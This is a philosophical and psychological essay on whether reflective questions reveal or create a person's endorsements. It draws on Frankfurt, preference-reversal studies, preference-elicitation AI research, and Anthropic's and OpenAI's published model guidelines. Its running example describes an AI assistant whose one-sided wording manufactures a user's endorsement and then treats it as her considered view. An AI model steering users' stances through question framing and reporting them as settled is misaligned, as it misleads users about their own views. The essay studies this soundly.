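# Whether Asking Someone to Reflect Reveals What They Endorse or Creates It

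## The question and the terms it needs

A reflective question is about whether someone stands behind a desire, value or plan, not merely whether she has it. Philosophers care about the answers because a desire that someone stands behind seems more her own than one she just finds in herself. Psychologists and survey researchers worry that people's answers about themselves can shift with the wording and order of the questions. Someone who answers "yes" may therefore be revealing a stance she already held or forming one in response to the question, and her answer looks the same from outside in either case.

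In an invented case, a woman tells an AI assistant that she wants a promotion, and mentions that the new job would take the evenings she now spends with her children. Before helping her apply, the assistant might ask, "Thinking of the career you have worked for, do you stand behind this?" or "Thinking of the parent you want to be, do you stand behind this?" It asks about the career, and she answers yes. She would have answered no to the question about being a parent, but neither she nor the assistant finds this out because the assistant never asks it. The assistant drafts her application as though the yes were her considered view.

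### Wanting something and standing behind it

Her wish for the promotion and her wish to be home at bedtime are first-order desires, meaning desires for something in the world. A second-order desire is a desire about another desire. For example, she may be glad of her ambition and want it to guide her choice, or she may wish that rank mattered less to her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on this distinction, but the distinction alone is enough to state the problem.

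How strongly she wants the job is separate from whether she endorses wanting it. A smoker can want a cigarette more than anything else at that moment and still wish she didn't want it.

A person endorses one of her own desires when she stands behind it, as opposed to merely having it. A second-order desire is not quite enough for endorsement, because second-order desires can conflict just as first-order ones do. The woman may be proud of her ambition when she thinks about her career and ashamed of it when she thinks about bedtime. To endorse the ambition, she has to take a side. Endorsing something is also different from predicting how it will feel. She could stand behind taking the job because her family needs the money, even if she expects to enjoy it less than her present one.

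### Four things a "yes" may be

Suppose she talked the promotion over with her husband last winter and made up her mind. Then when she says yes, she is reporting a settled stance, an endorsement she held before anyone asked and would give under any fair wording. The assistant has elicited it, in the strict sense of getting her to report what was already there.

Or suppose she has felt drawn to the job for weeks without ever asking herself whether to endorse or reject that feeling. In answering, she puts the feeling into words and probably makes it firmer. She had the feeling beforehand, but it was less than what she now claims.

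Or she may have had no view before she was asked. When she hears the question, she thinks of the salary, the children's ages and her mother who lives nearby, and decides the answer is yes. If those considerations are strong enough, any other fair question would have led her to the same answer. In that case, she formed her view by answering, but the wording did not determine what it was.

The remaining possibility is that the wording decided her answer. In that case, she said yes because the career question made her think of her fifteen years of work, and she would have said no to the parent question because it would have made her think of bedtime. This is manufacture, which means producing an endorsement that an equally fair wording would not have produced.

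A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are then in mind. Someone who reaches yes by considering the salary and the grandmother has constructed her preference, and so has someone swayed by the career wording. Only the second person's preference is also manufactured, meaning that the asker put it there. The fact that someone formed a preference on the spot therefore doesn't show that it came from the asker.

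Much depends on the word "fair", which is unlikely to be defined to everyone's satisfaction. As a working minimum, a fair wording contains nothing false, does not signal the answer the asker hopes for, and is one the person would accept as a proper way to ask her the question after seeing the alternatives. The career question and the parent question are both one-sided, but they seem equally so, and it is hard to see why either should be preferred.

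If that is right, the promotion case is a case of manufacture. One objection is that the woman would be accurately answering two different questions, because she stands behind the promotion as someone with a career but not as a parent. That may be so (psychologists have studied how a question can bring one of a person's roles to mind), but then the assistant has mistaken an answer about one role for an answer about the whole person and drafted the application on that basis. Another objection is that she has a settled no and the career wording distracted her from it. But a settled stance is by definition one that she would report under any fair wording, so anyone who makes this objection has to show that the career question was unfair, and the fact that she said yes is not enough to show that.

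### What each reading predicts

The readings differ in what an observer should find if they measure her view before the conversation, reword the question, or ask it again some weeks later.

| What the "yes" is | Measurement taken beforehand | Another fair wording | Later repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a settled stance | A clear yes | Yes | Yes, unless her circumstances have changed |
| Vague leaning made explicit | A weak or unsteady tilt towards yes | Mostly yes, with varying conviction | Yes, and more firmly than in the measurement beforehand |
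| Stance formed in answering that other fair wordings would also have produced | No view, or answers without a pattern | Yes | Yes, whether she remembers it or works it out afresh |
| Stance that an equally fair wording would have reversed | No view, a divided one, or even a contrary one | No | Follows the wording of the repeat, unless her earlier answer has stuck |

Repeating the question later is the weakest of these tests, though it may seem the most natural. If the assistant asks the career question again in a month, a second yes is what we would expect under all four readings. Even switching to the parent question may not help by then. She has already said yes once, and may have told a colleague or sent the application. People do not like to contradict themselves, so a manufactured stance can come to look settled.

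Measuring beforehand is better at distinguishing a report from a stance formed on the spot. It cannot distinguish a formed stance that is robust to wording from a manufactured one, since in both cases she may have had no stance to begin with. The measurement is also a question with its own wording, and it may start her thinking.

That leaves rewording, which bears directly on manufacture. Nobody can ask the same woman both questions fresh, so researchers give different wordings to different people at random, which measures the effect of wording on a group rather than on her. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of 100 users with her dilemma say yes to the career question, and 40 of 100 comparable users say yes to the parent question. Let *a* be the percentage who would say yes to either wording, *b* the percentage who would say yes only to the career question, and *c* the percentage who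 would say yes only to the parent question. Then *a* + *b* = 70 and *a* + *c* = 40, so *b* exceeds *c* by 30. Since *c* cannot be negative, *b* is at least 30. Since the three together cannot exceed 100, *b* is at most 60. So somewhere between 30 and 60 of the 70 people who said yes to the career question would have said no to the parent question. The data don't show which ones, so an assistant talking to one of the 70 learns that her yes is quite likely to depend on the wording, but not whether it does.

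### Why assistants face the question

A friend who knows the woman well might be able to check her yes against years of conversation, but an assistant may have little more than a few typed sentences and has to guess what lies behind them. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, distinguishes a user's immediate desires (what she is asking for) from her final goals (the deeper motivations behind the request). Anthropic wants Claude to attend to both, but warns it against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and tells it to ask for clarification where there is genuine ambiguity. An assistant that follows this guidance will therefore sometimes ask the user what she wants, and will have to choose how to word the question.

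Some designers have gone further and built chatbots mainly to ask questions. Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023), in *Thinking Assistants*, tested chatbots on a dilemma very close to the promotion. They recruited 80 people online and had them consider whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. One group wrote its thoughts in a blank box. The others talked for at least five minutes with a chatbot that only asked questions, one that only gave advice, or one that did both. Raters who did not know which group each participant was in counted the reasons and strategies each participant brought up, and found significantly more in the combined group than in any other. But the combined group did not report thinking more deeply, or becoming more aware of their preferences and values, than the other groups did.

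People in the combined group used more words about home than the advice group did, and more words about leisure than any other group. In one sample reply, the combined group's chatbot asks whether the person finds greater joy in professional milestones or puts personal time, health and relationships first. Such questions may have drawn out things that participants cared about all along, or they may have introduced topics that participants then politely discussed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the survey that participants took beforehand was a general scale of self-reflection and did not show which option they already favoured. The main outcome was also the amount of reasoning, and a person can reason at length towards an answer that another question would have reversed.

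The same researchers built a second assistant, for students choosing a research direction, on what they call a "saying-is-believing" approach. It is based on the idea that people who argue for a thought in their own words, and tie it to their own experience, come to find it more persuasive. The designers therefore expected answering to strengthen whatever the student answered. If the woman with the promotion explained her yes to such an assistant, her yes would probably be firmer at the end. On the designers' own theory, that firmness would be no evidence that she had held the stance beforehand.

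The choice of words matters more at scale. Anthropic notes that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It advises Claude to think of its responses as policies by imagining all the users who might plausibly send a given message. With the invented figures above, an assistant that habitually asked about careers would leave 30 more people in every hundred recorded as endorsing the promotion than one that habitually asked about parenthood, even though neither would have said anything untrue.

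### What the developers have published

Two developers have published long statements of how they want their models to treat what users want. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind a person would "endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn to write it herself. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in her interest. The standard depends on what someone *would* endorse, but the passage gives no procedure for finding that out. Claude may go by what she has said or by inference, without asking her to reflect. The question of what a person would endorse has a definite answer if her stance is settled, but it seems to have two answers for the woman in the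 example.

Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic hopes that AIs will help people "to reflect in ways they would endorse, including about ethics". This is a more demanding idea, because people would have to endorse how they reflect as well as what they conclude. The woman might be content with her yes but still object to having heard only the other question once she learned of the parent question.

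The honesty rules in the constitution do not quite cover the problem of wording. Anthropic forbids Claude from ever creating a false impression through selective emphasis, but allows it to choose what to emphasise when it consoles someone whose pet died of a preventable illness, provided that the picture stays accurate. Emphasis alone is therefore permitted, and the career question asserts nothing false about the side of her life it emphasises. A false impression could arise afterwards, if the assistant told her that she had thought it over and stood behind the promotion, and she believed that this described a more stable view than it did.

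OpenAI updated its counterpart document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the new text's five core values is human agency, which includes helping users to make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes the new text to mean that the model should check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection, though this is a paraphrase and not OpenAI's wording.

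Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an OpenAI example similar to the promotion case. A model helping someone compare job offers may draw on priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. Her earlier remark is a rough measurement of her priorities, made when nobody was asking her to endorse anything, and the assistant can compare a later yes with it. The problem remains, because the assistant still has to choose which remark to bring up. If she has mentioned both predictable hours and a long-held hope of running a department, it could remind her of either one.

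In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a version since superseded, OpenAI wanted models to avoid steering users with an agenda while working to understand their goals. But an assistant can create an endorsement without an agenda, for example by choosing the career question only because the conversation had been about work. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The promotion is a difficult case because the assistant can respect the woman's agency, tell her nothing false and check with her before acting, and still get a yes that depended on which question it asked.

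## The view that reflection uncovers a stance already held

On the most familiar view of reflection, the woman's yes can be right or wrong because it is about a stance she held before the assistant asked. She may never have put that stance into words, but a good question gets her to look at it. People often talk about themselves this way. Someone who says "I realised I never wanted to be a lawyer" thinks she has discovered something about herself. People also correct summaries of their views. If the assistant said "rank matters to you", the woman might reply that she cares about the work and could do without the title. She seems to be comparing the summary with something, and a stance she already holds is the obvious candidate.

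### Frankfurt's standing volitions

The best-known philosophical description of such a stance is in Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves her to act. She has a second-order desire when she wants to have a particular desire, and a second-order *volition* when she also wants that desire to be her will. A therapist who treats drug addicts has the second-order desire without the volition if she wants to feel a craving for the drug, so that she can understand her patients, but doesn't want the craving to make her take any.

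Frankfurt compares two addicts who both want the drug and also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay off the drug to win, and when the craving wins he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire wins. The two may take the drug equally often, but an interviewer who asked each man whether he endorsed his craving would discover a difference that already existed. It is hard to make sense of the unwilling addict without granting that some people have a stance before anyone asks about it.

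It doesn't follow that everyone does, and Frankfurt's account doesn't require it. It describes the structure of a person's desires at a given moment, whatever their history, and he allows that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. If the woman formed her volition ten seconds ago because the assistant mentioned her career, it meets the 1971 definition just as fully as one she has held since last winter.

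Whether the stance exists before reflection matters more in Frankfurt's later papers. Critics had asked why a second-order volition should count as the person's own stance, since it is one more desire and she might not endorse that one either. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he replied that the series of higher-order desires ends when she commits herself without reservation, much as someone checking a sum stops once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. But a sum has a correct answer before anyone checks it, whereas Frankfurt thinks the person's decision is part of what makes the desire her own, which sounds more like forming a stance than finding one.

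"The Faintest Passion" (1992) gives more support to the idea that reflection uncovers a stance. Frankfurt explains wholeheartedness there as satisfaction, meaning that the person has no restless tendency to change how things stand with her desires. Satisfaction is not a further act or thought, so it can last for years without her attending to it, and she could report it when someone asks. But her lack of restlessness has to come from understanding her own state of mind. The woman who talked the promotion over with her husband last winter can meet this requirement. A woman who has never thought about her ambition cannot, however calm she feels about it. So on Frankfurt's later account, a stance can exist before the assistant's question only if the person has already done some reflecting.

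In another essay, Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she cannot do it. Her case is a good example of a will that was there all along. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to learn about a person's will by asking, because she reached the wrong conclusion by reflecting and found this out only when she tried to act. If an assistant had asked her a week earlier whether she stood behind the adoption, she would have sincerely said yes.

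### Preferences that come out with experience

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed a similar hypothesis about behaviour, that people have coherent preferences but have to discover them. He suggested that people choose impulsively and inconsistently when a task is unfamiliar. With practice, real incentives and feedback, their choices become more consistent, and eventually they also take into account that other people are choosing sensibly. On this hypothesis, laboratory anomalies such as preference reversals (in which people rank two options differently depending on how they state the preference) occur mostly early and should shrink as people gain experience.

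Plott's hypothesis explains how someone can have a stance and still answer questions about it badly, but it gives the assistant little reason to rely on the woman's answer. Plott observes that economists care about individuals mainly because they care about groups in markets, committees and other organised settings. A market lets people trade repeatedly and see what they gain or lose. The woman will decide about this promotion once, and talking about it gives her no experience of the job. If Plott is right, her yes is the kind of early answer we should trust least.

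Growing consistency in people's choices is also weaker evidence for discovery than it looks, because practice could form a consistent preference as well as reveal one. A researcher could test this by giving comparable groups different wordings at the start and then the same experience. If people are discovering what they already wanted, the groups should end up making similar choices. If each group becomes consistent around a different choice, the initial wording has helped shape their preferences.

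In an earlier paper, *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but defended keeping it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a good reason for an economist to keep using the theory to design markets, but it gives us little reason to think that this woman has a stance on this promotion.

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson's own experiments had helped to show that people's choices depend on which other options are on offer. But in "Will I Like a 'Medium' Pillow?" (2008), he argued that researchers had generalised too far from such experiments, which they design to make contextual influences visible. He held that people also have inherent preferences, dispositions that don't depend on the context of choice and may lie dormant until someone meets the right object. A shopper may pick the medium pillow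 because it sits between a soft one and a firm one, but how well she sleeps on it won't depend on which other pillows were on the shelf.

This argument is persuasive about pillows but less so about endorsement. The woman may have a disposition to enjoy running a department, which no wording could give her or take away, and still not endorse letting that enjoyment decide whether she takes the promotion. Even before the assistant asks, she may also be disposed to *endorse* the promotion once she thinks about it. But in the original example she is also disposed to say yes to the career question and no to the parent question, and nobody would call that a settled stance.

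### Stance plus wording plus noise

The uncovering view fits a simple model of measurement:

*answer = stance + wording effect + noise*

Suppose she answers on a scale from −10 (firmly against) to +10 (firmly in favour), and her true stance is +2. The career question adds 3 to her answer and the parent question subtracts 3. Leaving noise aside, she answers +5 to the first and −1 to the second. The average is +2, which is her true stance.

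If she answers *k* differently worded questions, her average answer equals her stance plus the average wording effect plus the average noise. If the noise is independent from one answer to the next, the variance of its average shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*. But the wording effects cancel only if the set of wordings leans equally in both directions. If a questioner has ten ways of asking about careers and one of asking about children, the average will stay tilted towards careers however many answers he collects.

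The model makes the uncovering view precise, but a "stance" in it may be only a leaning. A settled stance must fall on the same side under any fair wording. If the wording can shift her answer by 3 in either direction, she will say yes to both questions only if her stance is above +3. At +6 she answers +9 and +3, so the wording changes how enthusiastic she sounds but not which side she takes. At +2 she answers +5 and −1, so the wording decides whether she says yes or no. Her average answer is still positive, but an assistant that reported this leaning as her considered endorsement would be overstating it.

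The averaging also cannot establish that she had a stance to begin with, because any set of numbers has an average, whether or not it corresponds to anything in her. Someone with no prior view might construct an answer of +5 when thinking about her career and −1 when thinking about bedtime, and these answers would also average +2.

Better evidence would be a regular pattern across people. If a wording moves everyone by the same amount, nobody says yes to the parent question and no to the career question. Of the 70 users in the earlier example who said yes to the career question, exactly 30 would have said no to the parent question, instead of somewhere between 30 and 60. People should also stay in roughly the same order, from most to least keen on the promotion, under each wording. That would show that something about each person is stable, but it might not be a stance. A woman whose mother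 lives next door may lean towards the promotion under every wording because she works out the answer afresh each time from that same convenient fact.

### AI systems that learn what people want by asking

Designers of AI systems have a practical reason to adopt the uncovering view, since a system meant to learn someone's preferences needs those preferences to exist already. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) build this view into their mathematics by representing a user's preferences as a function *f*, which takes an input, such as a news article, and returns her judgement of it. A language model questions her, and a predictor uses the transcript to imitate *f*. The aim is to match *f* as closely as possible with as little effort from her as possible, and the formula does not allow the questioning to change *f*.

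The method is called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In the main experiments, GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions. Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one elicitation method in one of three areas: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked some participants open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up borderline cases for a third group to judge. Other participants wrote down their preferences unaided, and in the article task some labelled existing examples instead.

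Open-ended questions produced significantly better predictions than the comparison methods for articles and email addresses, and did about as well as people's own written descriptions on the question about stolen bread. Li and colleagues scored the methods by the area under a curve of improvement over time, which rewards speed as well as accuracy. After the full five minutes, the GATE methods were still generally ahead, but often not by a statistically significant margin, so part of the questions' advantage was that they reached a similar result sooner.

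Some details suggest that people had judgements that their descriptions missed. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Participants who described their reading preferences rated how well their descriptions covered them at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. People may find it easier to recognise what they think about a case than to state a rule for it. These results are what we would expect if people already held the judgements but described them incompletely, though they might also have been making up their minds about each new case as it arrived.

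The second system was built for a task where the user has to say what a value means to her. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people what would make a simulated apple-picking agent "respectful" towards other agents whose orchards it might enter. Each participant commented on a varied set of examples. The system then used a language model to guess which features she was relying on, suggest others, and ask her whether they mattered. It also asked about a case that was hard to classify. The system used the whole conversation to classify whether new behaviour met her standard. In a second study, nine people used the same method to say what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone.

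The comparison system chose examples in the same way and had the user's explanations of them, but left out the reflective dialogue. In the apple study, balanced accuracy (which corrects for one label being more common than the other) was 68% with the dialogue and 59% without it. In the car study, accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, though the confidence interval for the gain was wide, from 4 to 27 points. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels reached 79% in the car study, but it needed five times as many examples.

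In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty participants chatted with a friendly bot called Day about work, food, friends and whatever else came up, over an average of 24 days. The researchers avoided asking about values in these chats. Participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 broad values, such as achievement and tradition. A model then answered questions as each participant might, using either the chats or the questionnaire scores, and participants rated the answers without knowing which was which. On a scale where 100% means "very much like me", the chat-based answers averaged 77%, the questionnaire-based answers 73% and answers based on random values 51%.

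The model also filled in the questionnaire on each participant's behalf. On a six-point scale, its answers were within one point of the participant's own 64% of the time, and the rank correlation at the level of values was about 0.58. Shown both value profiles without being told which was which, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the one from their own questionnaire. Even so, moderate agreement is what the stance-plus-noise model predicts for two sources as different as small talk and a formal questionnaire. Some of the agreement may reflect the participants' age group rather than the individuals, since a model given only what people in their twenties tend to value would get many answers nearly right.

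### Why good predictions do not show discovery

If a system questions someone and then correctly predicts her judgements, it may not have discovered what she already wanted, because the questions could have shaped any judgements she made afterwards. For example, one assistant might always ask about careers and another always about parenthood. Ten minutes later, each predicts how its users will rate a list of job advertisements. If the questions create stances that last ten minutes, both assistants will predict well, even though they have left comparable users with opposite views.

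In the GATE experiments, participants judged the test articles, bread scenarios and email addresses after the questioning, some while looking back at their transcripts. Li and colleagues had told them to trust their intuition over the transcript where the two conflicted, but could not check whether they did. The results therefore show that a transcript can be used to predict how someone judges just after producing it.

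Li and colleagues checked whether the language model, GPT-4, influenced people's answers. For each test question, they compared the proportion of people who said yes after talking to the model with the proportion who said yes after writing a description on their own, and found no shift. This is evidence against the model pushing everyone the same way. But the model adapted its questions to each person, so it could have moved some people towards yes and others towards no without changing the totals. The people writing descriptions had also just been asked to think about their preferences. Because no group judged the test cases without preparation, the comparison cannot show whether reflecting, with or without a chatbot, changed anyone's mind.

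The timing matters even more in Blair and colleagues' study, where participants labelled 50 scenarios after the reflective dialogue. The researchers scored both systems against these labels. Suppose the dialogue convinced someone that clearing up garbage is part of being respectful, and she labelled the scenarios accordingly. The system with access to the dialogue could use this to predict her labels, while the comparison system had less information. Some of the 9-point gain could then come from the dialogue changing the labels it helped to predict.

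This would probably not trouble Blair and colleagues, because they don't claim to uncover finished preferences. They write that in new situations people "actively construct their preferences rather than simply reveal them", and that reflection turns latent values into concrete preferences. Their interviews support this. Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the system's guesses and alternatives, though at least one kept their original view. That participant is better evidence for a prior stance than the accuracy figures are, because that person kept the same view even after reading suggestions that could have changed it.

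The questionnaire in Yun and colleagues' study is a somewhat better measure, because participants completed it before they saw any of the model's conclusions about them. But it was part of the same phase of the study as the chats, so participants may not have completed it before their first conversation. They rated the model's answers later, after the month of chatting and after exploring a map of the topics they had discussed.

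One participant had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable 5 out of 6. The model, answering for him, gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading its reasoning he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." To him it felt like finding something out about himself. He may have been right, and his questionnaire answer may have been careless. But the model had inferred a lack of concern from his silence, and Yun and colleagues suspect that its fluent explanation led him to doubt a value he held.

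## The view that the answer is built when the question is asked

In the stance-plus-noise model, a question's wording pushes the answer away from the person's stance. On the constructed-preference view, the person may have no stance. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) introduces this view with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic borrows the story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler.

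The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks the evidence mostly favours the view that people often put a preference together while they are answering, and that the method of asking helps determine what they come up with. The two alternatives are that people already have values and report them as they perceive them, perhaps with some error, or that they know their values as directly as they know the multiplication table.

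### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Slovic's main evidence is the preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. In the last of their three experiments, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel with 36 numbers. One of the pairs was:

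- a safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 in 36 of losing 100
- a long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150

The two bets pay almost the same on average, about 386 points for the safe bet, (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36, and about 385 for the long shot, (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36. One student chose the safe bet all three times he saw the pair. When he was then asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet if he owned it, his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. He had nothing to gain by exaggerating, because a spin of the wheel determined the offer, and he sold only if the offer was at least his price.

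Theories of rational choice assume *procedure invariance*, meaning that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should put the options in the same order, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale show the same parcel to be heavier. If the student's prices are accurate, the long shot is worth 550 points to him and the safe bet 400. He would rather have 550 points than 400, so he should have chosen the long shot, but he chose the safe bet.

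Another possible explanation is that his preferences are circular. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by adding a third option, a sum of cash between a person's two prices, which for this student might be 475 points. His choices would be circular if he took the long shot over 475 points and 475 points over the safe bet, but still chose the safe bet over the long shot. If he took 475 points over the long shot, his price of 550 would be inconsistent with his choices. Only 10% of the reversals they found were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, mostly because people had priced the long shot higher than their choices implied.

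The rates in the original experiments varied with the method of pricing. In the first experiment, for example, when people chose the safe bet they went on to price the long shot higher 83% of the time:

| Experiment | People analysed | Price requested | Stakes | Of the choices of the safe bet, share with the long shot priced higher | Of the choices of the long shot, share with the safe bet priced higher |
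|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second | 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third | 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

Random slips around a single ranking cannot produce these figures. Suppose that a proportion *p* of responses came from a true preference for the safe bet, and that people sometimes slipped when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that fitting their results would require values of *p*(1 − *p*) between 0.27 and 0.32, but *p*(1 − *p*) can never be more than 0.25.

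Economists had good reason to hope that the effect would go away. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". (Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences.) The paper lists thirteen reasons the result might be irrelevant to economics, including that people might behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. The reversals persisted even when Grether and Plott offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions.

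### A student who stood behind both answers

These experiments test what people prefer, not whether they endorse those preferences. The interviews after the third experiment came closer to asking for reflection. Sarah Lichtenstein asked the student with the 550-point price whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, and he said he was. When she pointed out the contradiction, he found it "kind of strange" but had no qualms.

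She then took him through a money pump, a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences. He would pay her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell her the safe bet for 401. She would be 149 points ahead and could start again. He agreed that the pattern "ain't so good" and considered changing something. To be consistent, he could price the long shot at 399 or less, but he didn't feel willing to sell it for that. He could instead choose the long shot, but he would still be happier playing the safe bet.

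On the uncovering view, at least one of his answers misreported what he wanted, and half an hour of questioning did not help him find out which. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students. Six changed at least one response after a little persuasion, three changed only after the money pump, and two refused to change anything. The nine who changed did so under pressure from an experimenter arguing for consistency, so their revised answers are weak evidence of what they had wanted all along.

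### Why the method of asking matters

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people work out each answer. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts with the amount she could win, because that is already a sum of money, and then adjusts it downwards for the chance of losing. She usually adjusts too little, so she overprices long shots with big prizes. When she chooses between two bets, she has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. In a later experiment, Slovic and two colleagues replaced the cash prizes with things like a week's pass to the cinemas in town, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

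Something similar happens with questions about public values. When researchers asked people to choose between two highway safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues think that people who choose put more weight on the most important feature because it gives them a reason they can easily defend, whereas people who fill in a number have to trade one feature against another.

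An assistant could do the same thing to the woman with the promotion. It could ask whether she would choose the job or her evenings at home, or how much extra pay would make up for each evening she lost. Both questions are reasonable, but one answer might favor taking the job and the other turning it down.

Slovic concludes that people construct their preferences on the spot, rather than reading them off a "master list", when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. He limits his conclusion to such options, and his examples include jobs and careers, so the promotion is a central case for his view.

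On this view, people can still have values before they are asked. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions in 1991. At one end, people have articulated values on everything, and a researcher only has to ask for them. At the other end, people have only basic values and must use them to derive an answer to each specific question. The woman may care deeply about her children, her work and the family's finances without having any view on this promotion. She would then have to work out how those values apply, and the question could influence how she does it.

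A researcher's position on this range affects what they find. *Eliciting Values In Health Services Research* (Burrows and Brown, 2017) describes a similar "continuum of philosophies" about how far people can formulate their values, and notes that different assumptions lead to different study designs and often to different conclusions.

### Answering from whatever comes to mind

In 1992, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a simple model of how people answer survey questions. In their model, a respondent has many considerations that bear on the issue and averages whichever ones come to mind.

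Suppose the woman has five considerations, and we give each an invented score for how strongly it favours the promotion:

| Consideration | Score |
|---|---|
| Her fifteen years of work | +3 |
| The salary | +2 |
| Her mother living nearby | +1 |
| The children's ages | −2 |
| Missing bedtime | −3 |

The career question makes her think of her years of work, the salary and bedtime. The average is (3 + 2 − 3) / 3, or about +0.7, so she says yes. The parent question makes her think of bedtime, the children's ages and the salary. The average is (−3 − 2 + 2) / 3, or −1, so she says no. Her five considerations and their scores are the same in both cases, and the question changes only which of them she thinks about.

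She could also give different answers to a question that favours neither side. If every set of three of the five considerations were equally likely to come to mind, six of the ten possible sets would give a yes, three would give a no, and one would be a tie. So if she answered yes on Monday and no on Thursday, the wording need not be the cause.

Her five considerations exist before she is asked the question, but they do not amount to a verdict. One could take their average, +0.2, as her true stance, but she never calculates it, and it depends on which considerations we list. Adding the prospect of a better pension, for example, would raise it.

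In this model, someone can also construct her answers and still be consistent. If another woman's considerations score +3, +2, +2, +1 and −1, even the least favourable sample of three averages above zero. She will say yes whichever three the question brings to mind, even if she works out the answer afresh every time.

### Preferences that shift to fit the decision

In the sampling model, the considerations keep their scores while the person decides. Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak found that the scores can change. For *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), they asked 80 students to rate how desirable various features of a job were, and how much weight they gave to commute, office, holiday and salary. After an unrelated task, the students received two job offers. One had a short commute and a private office, but low pay and little holiday. The other had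 better pay and more holiday, but a long commute and a cubicle.

The researchers also put one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and most students chose the job in the better location. When the students rated the same features again, their ratings had moved in favour of the job they chose, even though an office's location doesn't affect how unpleasant a cubicle is.

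Simon and colleagues explain these *coherence shifts* with a model in which people's judgments of the features and their preferences between the jobs influence each other. A feature that someone likes makes her slightly prefer the job that has it. That preference makes the job's other good features seem better and its drawbacks less important, which strengthens the preference. This continues until her view of the features fits one job well and she can choose it with confidence.

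This would explain why the shifts begin before people commit. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the difference in location and told another 80 students to put off deciding, because a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs. The students rated the features again before anyone asked which job they were leaning towards. Those who later chose the better-paid job had already shifted towards it, but those who chose the other job showed no reliable shift at that stage. The shifts were modest, and the researchers note that they found no evidence of outright preference reversals.

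If the woman's thinking works like this, a question about her career could bring her fifteen years of work to mind and also change how much she thinks bedtime matters. By the time she says yes, she may sincerely think it matters less than she thought that morning. She could truthfully tell the assistant that she had taken the children into account.

How long the shifts last depends on what researchers measure. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues repeated the job experiment with 28 students and asked them to rate the features again a week later. By then the desirability ratings had returned to about where they started, and the importance ratings mostly had too. Before the choice, students gave the chosen job's strong and weak points the same average importance, 5.7 out of 8. Immediately afterwards the averages were 5.9 for the strong points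 and 4.57 for the weak ones, and a week later they were 5.16 and 4.75. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shifts faded within 15 minutes.

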